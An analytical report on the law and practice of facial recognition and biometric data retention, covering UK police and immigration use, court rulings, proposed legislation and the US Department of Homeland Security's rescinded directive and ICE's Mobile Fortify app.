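The Investigatory Powers Act has special rules for *bulk personal datasets*, which are large collections of data mostly about people of no interest to the authorities. Oswald and colleagues think a store of CCTV images that an agency keeps for analysis almost certainly counts as one. But the rules apply only to the intelligence agencies, so the police can hold the same footage without being bound by them. The researchers see no valid argument for this gap in the law.

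Even a conscientious police force may struggle to weigh the code properly if it doesn't know what its software can do. In a May 2026 letter, Webster warned that forces were buying biometric and AI tools without fully understanding them. He had spoken to such forces directly or heard about them from others, according to Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026). The watchdog's warning is not a count, so it doesn't show how many forces have the problem.

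Campaigners disagree about how far to restrict access to council cameras. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* accepts that there may be a case for letting police use a council's network temporarily for facial recognition, under strict conditions, but opposes constant access. This distinction could be useful when governments change, because a police force that must request each connection can give less access to a minister who wants wider surveillance than a force with a permanent connection can.

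### Custody photographs of people never convicted

By 1872, British police had more than 43,000 photographs of suspects. An arrest today may leave police with a person's DNA, fingerprints and photograph, but the law treats the photograph differently from the other two. The Home Office's consultation describes the rules for these records and for the photographs that other parts of government hold.

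| Record | Why the state has it | What governs how long it is kept |
|---|---|---|
| DNA and fingerprints | A police investigation | The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, with a commissioner to oversee it |
| Custody photographs | An arrest | Rules that leave the police more discretion, with no specific statutory oversight |
| Passport photographs | An application for a passport | The Royal Prerogative, under which the government keeps them for 80 years |
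| Immigration photographs | An application for permission to enter or stay | The UK Borders Act 2007, for most kinds of application |

In 2012 the High Court ruled that the way the Metropolitan Police kept custody photographs was unlawful, in a case brought by two people known as RMC and FJ. Computer Weekly reports that the court ruled this way because the police treated people without a conviction in the same way as people with one, and because the six-year retention period was disproportionate. Big Brother Watch says the court condemned the indefinite retention of photographs. On either account, police could not lawfully go on treating the photographs of unconvicted people as they had.

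Two years later, in 2014, the police gained a much more powerful way of using the same photographs when a national tool for retrospective facial recognition became available. Forces now run more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database. The tool made it more important to carry out the ruling, because each search can compare a face from a crime scene with the photographs of people who were arrested and never convicted.

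The police still haven't fully done so. Eastaugh found that in the year to March 2024 forces "continue to retain and use images" of people they had arrested but who were never charged or summonsed. According to Big Brother Watch, the database holds hundreds of thousands of photographs of innocent people. It blames the police for relying on people to request deletion instead of going through the databases by hand. This mainly helps people who know that the police have kept their picture, and many of those affected are unaware of it.

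In February 2026 Webster reported that police were still trying to make their retention of photographs lawful, proportionate and consistent. Several of his predecessors had raised the problem. He wants Parliament to set the retention rules in statute, which would bring the rules for photographs closer to those for DNA and fingerprints.

The police did not carry out the ruling in full, but the changes of government since then, from the coalition to the Conservatives and then to Labour, don't explain this. No minister had to repeal the ruling or argue for a new reading of it. The need to review old records by hand made delay easier. The contrast with DNA and fingerprints suggests that it also matters whether someone has the job of checking compliance. This comparison is limited because the records differ in other ways, and even the stronger DNA and fingerprint system built up a backlog when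 its commissioner left.

The police have a serious case for a large database of custody photographs, which officers use to identify people who are wanted, missing or vulnerable. According to the Home Office, retrospective facial recognition led to 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024, which shows that the database is useful. A detective would also understandably want to keep the photograph of a suspect whom prosecutors never charged, since a lack of evidence in one case doesn't rule out an offence in another. But the Home Office does not break down the 127 arrests by the kind of photograph that produced the match, so it is unclear how much the police would lose by deleting the photographs of unconvicted people.

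Those people also bear a risk that others don't, because every search includes their photographs and a false match can bring the police to their door. A more accurate algorithm would reduce that risk. In November 2026 the Home Office announced that it had tested one for retrospective searches and that forces could start using it in 2027. It described the algorithm as highly accurate and free of bias. Better software will also make each stored photograph more useful to the police, including the ones they should have deleted.

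### Passport, immigration and driving licence photographs

Custody photographs cover only people the police have arrested, so searching them can't identify a suspect who has never been in custody. This is the main practical argument for searching other photo records. The passport database holds photographs of 46 million people. Big Brother Watch, citing an investigation by Liberty Investigates, reports that police have secretly run hundreds of facial recognition searches on it since at least 2019.

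Hundreds of searches over several years is few compared with 300,000 a year on the police database. The first figure is too rough to show whether use rose or fell when Labour took over from the Conservatives in 2024. Privacy International wants the law to require every force to publish how often it searches each database. Those counts would at least let researchers compare the years before and after an election.

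The government holds passport data, including the photographs, for 80 years under the Royal Prerogative, an old and very general set of powers that ministers exercise in the name of the Crown without needing an act of Parliament. The police rely on common law powers to use facial recognition. Officials could therefore open a collection made for travel documents to criminal investigations without asking Parliament to amend a list of permitted purposes. They treated existing powers as sufficient and did not announce the new use. In December 2025, at least six years after the searches began, the Home Office asked the public under what conditions police should be able to search other government databases. Consulting before the first search would have been an open revision of the rules, but by December 2025 police had already had access under both Conservative and Labour governments.

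Immigration photographs have a firmer statutory basis, at least for storage. The UK Borders Act 2007 sets how long the government may keep biometrics from most applications. This time limit restricts how many photographs are available to search, but not who may search them or for what crimes.

The time limit on passport photographs offers little protection. A photograph submitted in 2026 can stay in the database until 2106, so any rule on searching it would have to last as long as sixteen full five-year parliaments.

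The size of the passport database also makes false matches more likely. If a search had the error rate that the National Physical Laboratory found for live software, one in 60 million comparisons, the expected number of false matches would be

46,000,000 ÷ 60,000,000 ≈ 0.8

Slightly more than half of searches would then return at least one wrong person. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the police may use different software and settings, and pictures from crime scenes are often poor. An officer who asks for the ten closest faces will always get ten, and at most one can be the suspect's unless the database holds duplicates.

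Privacy International would object even if the software made no mistakes, because people hand over a photograph in order to travel, and using it to investigate crime may be incompatible with that purpose. Big Brother Watch would limit police searches to databases of known offenders. It cites *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the blanket retention of biometric data from people without convictions, and argues that searching population-wide databases is probably unlawful too. The case is only partly comparable, because a passport office has a good reason to keep photographs of people who have done nothing wrong. A court would have to decide separately whether the police may search them.

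JUSTICE, a law reform charity, would allow searches of passport, immigration and driving licence photographs only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and with independent authorisation. The police could still search for a murderer who has never been arrested, but would have to show somebody outside the force that other methods had failed. Privacy International would go further and require a judge to approve each search, and a record of refused requests. Such records would help outsiders see whether a new government had changed the practice.

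The government is seeking police access to driving licence records through legislation, which is more open than the secret passport searches. Clause 95 of the Crime and Policing Bill, which was before the House of Lords in February 2026, would let a minister make regulations giving police digital access to these records for "purposes relating to policing or law enforcement". Big Brother Watch sees the clause as a way to open tens of millions more photographs to facial recognition. The stated purpose covers almost everything the police do, and regulations would set the details, so a later home secretary could widen access without a new act of Parliament.

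If a new law cut off police access to government databases such as passport photographs, forces could still turn to commercial face search engines, unless the law also covered private databases. In 2024 Liberty Investigates revealed that Metropolitan Police computers had accessed PimEyes, which searches for faces on the internet, 2,337 times in three months. According to Big Brother Watch, there were no restrictions on which officers could use it, and officers did not have to make official records of their searches.

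## Live facial recognition by police in England and Wales

Live facial recognition is easier to notice than a search of passport photographs, because police have to put a van or a camera in the street and send officers to stop people. But Parliament has never passed an act specifically about it. Each force decides in its own policy where to put the cameras and whose faces to look for.

### The law the police rely on

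Police have a common law duty to prevent and detect crime, and the courts accept that this duty lets them collect and use information, including pictures taken in public. Most limits on this power come from three statutes that also cover many other activities.

- The *Human Rights Act 1998* brings in the ECHR, whose Articles 8, 10 and 11 protect private life, expression and assembly. Police may interfere with these rights only under rules that are clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and only as far as is proportionate.
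- The *Data Protection Act 2018* treats a face template that identifies someone as sensitive data. Police may process it only when strictly necessary, and have to assess the risks first.
- The *Equality Act 2010* makes public bodies consider discrimination, for example whether the software makes more mistakes with Black people.

The home secretary's surveillance camera code and guidance from the College of Policing add some detail, and each force sets the rest in its own policy. Both main court cases were about a force's policy.

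### Two challenges to police discretion

Ed Bridges, from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds he was in, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. The High Court sided with the police, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against them. It found that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The court did not find the two deployments disproportionate or forbid the technology, but a force that wanted to keep using it needed a better policy and a proper check for bias.

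The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted a revised policy on live facial recognition on 11 September 2024. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged it. In February 2024 police had stopped Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge because the software matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, feared that the cameras would discourage people from going to protests.

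They lost on 21 April 2026. According to the press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy allows live facial recognition in only three situations:

- at crime hotspots and places linked to missing people
- in protective security operations, including major events and critical national infrastructure
- where specific intelligence indicates that a person the police are looking for is likely to be at a particular place.

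For each situation, the policy sets criteria for the watchlist and the location. Officers must then assess whether the deployment is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from protesting lawfully. A senior officer must authorise it, normally a superintendent or above under the College of Policing's guidance. A trained operator watches the feed while the cameras run, and the policy also requires a review. The judges called these requirements "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch.

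The dispute was mainly about the hotspots, which the policy lets police identify partly from "operational experience". The claimants thought this could justify cameras in almost any busy part of London. The judges read the phrase to mean the force's collective, evidence-based experience, used alongside crime data and intelligence. They added that the criteria don't include the number of people in a street, and that quiet places can qualify while many busy ones don't.

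The police won, but the ruling is narrow. Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police have the power to use live facial recognition. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the public sector equality duty, or challenge deployments at major events as such. The judges refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they work, because neither question would determine whether the policy was lawful. The judgment may not settle the law. In Bridges's case, the Court of Appeal overturned a High Court decision in favour of the police.

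The most important fact about the rules' durability is that the Metropolitan Police wrote the policy the court approved and can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament. The Bridges ruling prevents the force from deleting the criteria for watchlists and locations. But the force could add a fourth situation in which it can use the cameras, or put more kinds of people on the watchlist. If the new policy were as clear as the old one, a challenger would have to argue that it was disproportionate, which neither claimant argued in 2026. The challenger would also have to wait for a judgment. The court ruled on the 2024 policy nineteen months after the force adopted it, and the cameras were in use throughout.

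A force can also use facial recognition in new ways that its existing policy already allows. In mid-May 2026, less than a month after the judgment, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, according to *England* (2026), an article by Statewatch, which monitors state surveillance in Europe. The protest was a "Unite the Kingdom" march organised by the far-right activist known as Tommy Robinson, and the cameras were in a part of Camden that marchers were likely to pass through. The police may have had good reasons to expect wanted people there, but they now have a precedent that could be used to justify live facial recognition at protests by a later government's critics.

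### How much the police use it

Statewatch names 14 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales as having used live facial recognition. At least four, Cambridgeshire, Hampshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley, first used it in the six months before its article appeared. In 2025 the government said it would provide ten vans for seven forces, and in January 2026 it promised another 40. The Home Office describes an £11 million investment as tripling the number of vans. Going from ten to 50 would be a fivefold rise, so its count probably includes vans that forces already had.

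Most of this growth took place under Labour, but it began under the Conservatives. In April 2024, three months before losing power, the Conservatives announced about £55 million over four years for facial recognition, some of it for mobile units. After the riots that summer, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of the technology. Both parties wanted more facial recognition and neither needed to change the rules to get it, so the change of government didn't test whether the rules would withstand a change in policy.

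The arrest figures vary widely. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from more than three million scans in the year to September 2025. The table compares this with other figures from Statewatch, with figures for the Croydon pilot from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and with figures for British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

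| Operation | Faces scanned | Arrests | Scans per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 962 | More than 3,100 |
| Essex Police, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | About 18,800 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | More than 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| London, January to April 2026 | 1.7 million | 44 | About 38,600 |
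| British Transport Police trial in London | More than 500,000 | None | (not applicable) |

The two London figures for 2026 are hard to reconcile. If the Croydon arrests were spread evenly over six months, about 87 happened between January and March 2026. That is about twice the 44 arrests reported for the whole of London over a slightly longer period. The lower figure may leave out some deployments or count only some kinds of arrest. Until the police publish comparable figures for each deployment, nobody can tell from these numbers whether the technology is becoming more or less productive.

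The rail trial cost £320,000 and produced one false match. It scanned about as many faces as the Croydon pilot, so the number of faces scanned doesn't determine the number of arrests. The choice of place and watchlist probably matters a lot, as does having officers nearby to stop people. A rule that limits deployments to well-chosen places might therefore reduce arrests only slightly.

Arrest figures also don't cover everything officers do after an alert. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, according to the Home Office, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification requirements. The other 79 were on the watchlist because of their past offences and the conditions they must follow. Many people will think this a good use, but it shows that a watchlist can include people whom the police have no immediate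 reason to arrest, and a later policy could add groups with less serious records.

By mid-2026, the Metropolitan Police were also testing handheld devices for operator-initiated facial recognition, according to Statewatch. The policy that the High Court approved covers only live facial recognition, so its three permitted situations do not limit the use of these devices.

### Did the cameras reduce crime in Croydon?

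The Croydon pilot used cameras on lampposts instead of vans. Operators switched the cameras on and monitored them remotely while officers waited in the street. The Home Office reports that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The Metropolitan Police then announced plans for similar cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026.

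A fall of 10.5% doesn't show that the cameras reduced crime by 10.5%. To estimate their effect, we need to know what happened in similar areas without them:

effect of the cameras ≈ change in Croydon − change in similar areas

The Home Office gives no comparison area. If crime also fell by 7% in similar areas without the cameras, to take an invented figure, the cameras could account for only about 3.5 percentage points of the 10.5% fall. The Home Office also doesn't say how many offences there were, and small numbers fluctuate more. If offences happen independently at a steady rate, with about *N* in each period, the percentage change between two periods has a standard deviation of about √(2 ÷ *N*). With 300 offences in each period, that is about 8%, so a fall of 10.5% could plausibly be due to chance. With 2,000, it is about 3%, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the fall. Real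 crime fluctuates more than this because one burglar can commit a dozen offences.

Even a real fall in crime might have other causes. The pilot brought officers to the town centre, and their presence alone could deter crime. Police also tend to choose a place when its crime rate is unusually high, and unusually high rates often fall anyway. Some offenders may have moved to a nearby town centre. The 173 arrests are better evidence that the system found wanted people, including suspects in rape and kidnap cases, although the police might have caught some of them by other means.

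According to Statewatch, the Metropolitan Police counted only one false alert in Croydon. At the error rate that the National Physical Laboratory measured for a threshold of 0.6, a watchlist of 10,000 images would have produced about 78 false alerts. The force may have used a shorter list or a higher threshold, which it could later change. When Statewatch asked for the full evaluation, the force had not released it and said that its annual report, due around October 2026, would include information on the project.

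### From one port to civil immigration enforcement

Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, has its own policy on live facial recognition. Its watchlist and range of locations widened within a year, with no general election in that time.

| Date | Where | Whom the cameras look for |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | One port, as a trial | People returning after deportation |
| February 2026 | A specified port or ports | People with deportation orders, or wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime |
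| October 2026 | Wherever the policy's authorisation rules allow | People sought for administrative as well as criminal reasons |

The first version of the Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement facial recognition policy* (2025), published on 5 November 2025, described a "time-limited" trial at a port. The port was Holyhead in north Wales, where ferries arrive from Ireland, and two police forces supplied the staff and equipment, according to PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025). The policy's update history dates version 2.0 to 24 February 2026, and by then the Home Office referred to deployments at a port "or ports". The watchlist was still fairly narrow, as Biometric Update's *UK live facial recognition trial on again at Holyhead for immigration enforcement* shows.

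Version 2.3 of the policy followed on 8 October 2026. Under its rules, as summarised in the Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), officials must justify each deployment, restrict the watchlist and have a person make the decision, and they may not take enforcement action on an alert alone. But the policy now covers administrative immigration work, where officials may suspect no crime. This work also comes under the general part of data protection law instead of the part written for criminal law enforcement. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the change a difference in kind. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, was more worried about the watchlists. The Home Office's digital visa records have contained errors, and a wrong record could lead officers to stop someone who has the right to be in the country.

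By early November the Home Office was also considering transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

None of this required a change to the legal basis. In its legal document for the February deployments, the Home Office relied on "implied powers" from the Immigration Act 1971, which was passed decades before this software existed. These are powers that the act doesn't state but that officials consider necessary for the work it gives them. The limits on the software's use were in a policy that the department revised itself. The Home Office published the revisions, but Parliament did not vote on them, and anyone who had accepted a short trial at one port had no formal chance to object before the policy covered much more.

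A change of government might well speed this up. PublicTechnology reports that in October 2025 the Conservatives proposed more facial recognition as part of a plan to detain and deport 150,000 people a year. In government, they would inherit a working system, a policy that already allows administrative use, and Labour's legal arguments for it.

### What the new law would do

The government opened its consultation on 4 December 2025. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), the minister acknowledged privacy concerns and said the government wanted a clearer legal framework to support the adoption of facial recognition. The framework is therefore meant both to limit police use of the technology and to help it expand.

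The Home Office had promised a response within 12 weeks, but it came on 4 November 2026, almost 38 weeks after the consultation closed. In between, the police used live facial recognition at a protest, the Metropolitan Police announced the cameras for the West End, and Immigration Enforcement widened its policy. In June, Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported that critics thought the police were "rushing ahead" without regulation. The delay did not stop the government from writing strict rules later, but by then more forces had equipment and trained staff.

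The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes a law for England and Wales that would give police and other public bodies specific powers to use these technologies, and specific obligations. The new oversight body would check compliance, and in extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology. There would also be a statutory code for the police and a separate one for businesses. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the framework would also cover some safeguarding work by public bodies.

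The injunction power would be a real change, because William Webster, the present commissioner, has no such power. But its use would depend on having someone in post with enough staff to investigate, and the existing office was recently vacant for more than a year.

The law is also supposed to keep up with new technologies, and Webster considers it essential that Parliament can add them to it. Adding a tool that the police already use would bring it under the code and the regulator. But because the framework grants powers as well as imposing duties, adding a tool that the police had hesitated to try could give them clear authority to use it.

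Webster welcomed the plans but listed seven matters that the government had left open:

- which safeguards will be in the act and which in the code
- how to measure necessity and proportionality
- who decides whether a particular use works and is acceptable
- what meaningful oversight will involve in practice
- how national technical and operational standards will develop
- how anyone will enforce the rules for businesses
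- whether the new body will have enough resources.

He had also seen forces run their deployments differently, and national standards might correct this. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new law, had not yet reached Parliament when he published the list on 17 November 2026.

Police leaders mostly support the plan because they want more legal certainty when they use the technology. Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, argues that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals" (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)). Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, accepts that the technology had a difficult start but thinks it will catch many more criminals and make people safer if an officer makes the final decision and there are proper safeguards and independent oversight.

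Big Brother Watch (2026) also wants legislation, but for the opposite reason. It objects that facial recognition has spread through police forces and private companies without a specific law. It wants the police to stop live deployments until Parliament legislates, and then to use the technology only in the most exceptional circumstances. Liberty, the human rights organisation whose lawyers represented Bridges, called for a ban after he won. Its response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), also covers questions such as which organisations the law should apply to and who should decide when they can use the technology.

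JUSTICE would define the law's scope by what a tool does. The law would cover any tool that police or other public bodies use for law enforcement if it identifies, monitors, profiles or draws conclusions about people. Those bodies would include local councils, the tax authority and the benefits department. A minister could not then avoid the rules by giving a task to another department or buying a product with a different name. But the law would be very broad, and Parliament would have to make sure that rules suitable for live facial recognition don't also burden much simpler software.

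### Which limits a minister could change

Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, recommends putting general rules, oversight and key safeguards in the act and detailed rules in secondary instruments (Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*). This is sensible for a law about changing technology, but it leaves open what counts as a detail. The rank of the authorising officer may be one, but the list of people the cameras can look for is not, because it determines who the system affects.

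The act seems likely to include one limit the government has announced, that police use must be intelligence-led and proportionate. The Home Office explains that officers would use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This test is easy to meet, because somebody wanted by the police could nearly always be present in a busy shopping street. The Metropolitan Police's own policy is stricter in one of its three situations, where it requires specific intelligence indicating that a person is likely to be there.

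Suppose the act contains only this general test, and the code limits watchlists to people wanted for serious offences. A new home secretary revises the code to add people suspected of minor offences, and later people who have broken immigration rules. The act would remain unchanged, but most people would have lost their protection. Immigration Enforcement's policy has already widened in much this way.

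If the list were in the act, the home secretary would need a vote in both houses of Parliament to change it. A government with a large majority would usually win, but opponents would have time to organise, and the public would know what was changing. As a compromise, Parliament could let ministers tighten the watchlist rules through the code but require an act to loosen them. The government could then respond quickly to a new risk without letting its successor expand the system just as quickly.

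Under the Human Rights Act, a court can quash a police policy, and usually a minister's code, if it breaches the convention. If an act of Parliament breaches the convention, the court can only declare the act incompatible and leave Parliament to decide what to do. A broad power in an act would therefore be harder to challenge than the police policies are now, although a narrow list in an act would protect people better than a narrow list in the code.

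### If Britain left the ECHR

In 2025 both the Conservatives and Reform UK promised to take Britain out of the ECHR, mainly to make deportations easier. Although neither promise was about cameras, leaving would affect legal challenges to police facial recognition, because Bridges won mainly on Article 8, and Thompson and Carlo relied entirely on convention rights.

To remove these rights completely, a government would have to repeal the Human Rights Act and leave the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires six months' notice. Doing so would affect some existing safeguards more than others.

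| Safeguard | Where it comes from | After both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rules must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary use | Articles 8, 10 and 11 | Lost, unless another law requires it |
| Use must be proportionate | The same articles, and partly data protection law | Weaker, though police would still have to show strict necessity for sensitive data |
| Police must consider the effect on protests | Articles 10 and 11, and police policy | Depends on the policy or the new act |
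| Police must consider discrimination | Equality Act 2010 | Remains |
| A force must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to | Common law | Remains, but the force can change the policy |
| Operators must consider the camera code | Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 | Remains until a new law replaces it |

The first row is the most serious loss. At present the police need a reasonably precise policy because a court may find a vague one unlawful under Article 8. Without Article 8, a force could keep its current policy for years out of habit, or because officers find it useful. But if a new chief constable or home secretary wanted more freedom, the force could more easily replace it with a page of general principles. A claimant could still use data protection and equality law, and part of the Bridges ruling rested on the equality duty. Under those laws, a court considers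 whether the police need the data and have considered discrimination, and it has less reason to insist on published limits on who can be on a watchlist and where the cameras can be used.

Parliament could reduce this dependence by writing the Bridges requirements into the Police Reform Bill. The act would bar forces from using live facial recognition without published, specific criteria for watchlists and locations, and would let anyone affected ask a court to enforce them. A later government could repeal these rules too, but it would have to do so deliberately, not as a side effect of leaving a treaty for other reasons.

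## The US Department of Homeland Security's facial recognition directive

The United States is a harder test of rules on use than Britain's 2024 election was. In September 2023, under President Biden, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Directive 026-11, which set rules on facial recognition for all its agencies. These agencies include Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which checks travellers at the border, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising mass deportations, and his officials took over the department's systems and the power to change its rules.

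### What the directive required

The first three rules below are in ID Tech's *DHS Report Details Accuracy Rates in Federal Facial Recognition Programs* (2025). The other two are in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*.

- Agencies had to test the technology for bias.
- US citizens could opt out, except where the purpose was law enforcement.
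- Officers could not take enforcement action on the basis of a match alone.
- The department would not use the technology to target people for exercising their constitutional rights, or for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking".
- New technologies had to go through a process of review and approval.

These rules all govern use, and none of them requires the department to hold fewer photographs or keep its databases separate. The opt-out's exception for law enforcement is also large, because it covers an agent who stops somebody in the street to check their immigration status.

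### How far the department carried it out

The directive required a report on how the technology performed, which DHS published on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. The department had identified 14 uses of the technology and selected eight for the report, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*. Fully operational systems, such as identity checks at airports, worked more than 99% of the time on average.

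The tests also found faults. Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* describes a TSA prototype whose software detected the face in a picture between 88% and 97% of the time, depending partly on skin tone. TSA added a manual step that takes two or three seconds. In some CBP systems, matching rates differed between groups by up to about three percentage points. DHS had designed the tests to detect only differences of five points or more, so it couldn't tell whether the smaller ones were real.

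Seven of the eight uses were identity checks on travellers. The eighth was for investigating child sexual abuse, and investigators had to exhaust other techniques first and corroborate any lead. The report is therefore good evidence that DHS tested its airport systems, but it offers little information about immigration arrests, where the next administration expanded the technology most.

Compliance was weaker on oversight. In 2025, staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, examined TSA's use of facial recognition. They found that the DHS chief privacy officer had not carried out a compliance review that the directive required, according to *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025), by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center. The DHS inspector general also found the department's monitoring of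 compliance inadequate, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The new administration is not solely to blame for the missing review, because Biden's officials had sixteen months to do it.

### Removed from the website, or rescinded?

The directive was still on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 and disappeared shortly afterwards. Removing it from the website doesn't by itself cancel it. A directive ends when an official with the authority rescinds or replaces it, which can happen before the page comes down or not at all.

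A DHS spokesperson called the directive's removal routine maintenance and said that such changes "do not represent a change in policy", according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. But when the oversight board's staff asked whether the directive still applied, the department could not confirm that it did. The staff recommended that DHS restore the directive or issue a similar one. In November 2025 EPIC (2025) and 24 other organisations also asked the chief privacy officer whether the directive still applied.

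Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that DHS rescinded the directive on or before 14 February, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. That date is compatible with the website record, since a rescinded document can stay online for a while. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reviewed records in February 2026 and reported that DHS had removed its department-wide limits on facial recognition and dismantled centralised privacy reviews.

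The WIRED report makes it more likely that DHS rescinded the directive, but the public record does not settle whether it is still in force. If it is, ICE has probably broken it, which would be evasion. If DHS rescinded it, the department did so quietly and then described the change as website maintenance.

The change of administration is a more convincing cause here than in Britain. In the Biden administration's last week, the department's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, was still praising its rules as the most stringent of any federal agency. But some expansion in the use of facial recognition had already begun. In September 2024 ICE placed an order of up to about $1.1 million with Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs copied from social media. A follow-on contract a year later was reportedly worth $9.2 million in total.

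### How Mobile Fortify works

By June 2025 ICE agents had a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which identifies people from their faces or fingerprints. The news site 404 Media obtained the department's *privacy threshold analysis* of the app, a short assessment of whether a new tool needs a full privacy study. That document and other reporting by 404 Media show how a scan works:

1. An agent photographs a person they have encountered, or somebody who is with that person.
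2. The app sends the photograph to the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP uses to check people entering and leaving the country.
3. If the service finds no match, the agent can use the phone's camera to capture the person's fingerprints. The app compares these with IDENT, the largest biometric database in the US government.
4. If there is a match, the app shows the person's name, date of birth and immigration file number, and whether they have a deportation order, according to 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants*.
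5. DHS keeps the photograph for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* adds that ICE does not let people decline the scan.

An agent can also run a "Super Query", which searches for vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms connected with the person, according to EPIC's letter.

Much of this infrastructure is older than the app. CBP was already using its face-matching system when it published DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018). Congress had ordered the agency to record arrivals and departures biometrically. Connecting these systems to a phone in the street was newer. The app's user manuals show that it links records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million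 Images*.

| Part of the system | At the border | With Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Where officials take the photograph | At airports and other ports of entry | Wherever an agent meets somebody |
| Whose face they check | Travellers | Anyone the agent chooses |
| How long DHS keeps a citizen's photograph | Up to 12 hours | 15 years |
| Whether a citizen can refuse | Yes | No |

US citizens' right to refuse face scans at the border, including at airports, outlasted the directive's disappearance. Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025) reported in October that citizens could still opt out there, even as CBP extended the checks on everyone else. Citizens cannot refuse a face scan on the street, however.

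According to EPIC, the privacy threshold analysis found that Mobile Fortify needed a full privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing ones were sufficient. They relied partly on a 2019 assessment of a database about people whom ICE was investigating or could deport, but the app also collects data about other people. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the threshold analysis to 1 February 2025, while EPIC dates it to 12 May. If the earlier date is right, DHS was preparing the app while the directive was still on its website.

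### Mistakes, citizens and protesters

ICE had used the app 100,000 times by early February 2026, according to WIRED. London's Metropolitan Police scan about that many faces in two weeks but delete the biometric data of passers-by who don't match. Some of the American scans took place during Operation Metro Surge, in which DHS sent thousands of agents to Minnesota. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) cites a Minneapolis city estimate of 4,000 arrests in that operation. Nobody has published how many of those arrests began with a scan.

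A CBP official testified that during one immigration raid the app gave two different names for the same detained woman. Both were wrong, as 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports. One case is no error rate. But at the rate that the National Physical Laboratory measured for British live software, a search of the 200 million images first reported for the app would produce

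200,000,000 ÷ 60,000,000 ≈ 3.3 false matches

on average. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a larger figure for the government databases behind the app, and a search of all those images would produce about 20. ICE may use better software, a stricter threshold or only part of the collection, so the true number could be much lower. The accuracy figures from airports don't settle the matter either. TSA's main system compares a traveller with the photograph on their own ID, which is a far easier task than finding an unknown person among hundreds of millions.

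The consequences of a wrong match depend on how agents act on it. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told him that a match was a "definitive determination" of a person's status, even if the person had a birth certificate. At the border, CBP, which built the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match, according to EPIC.

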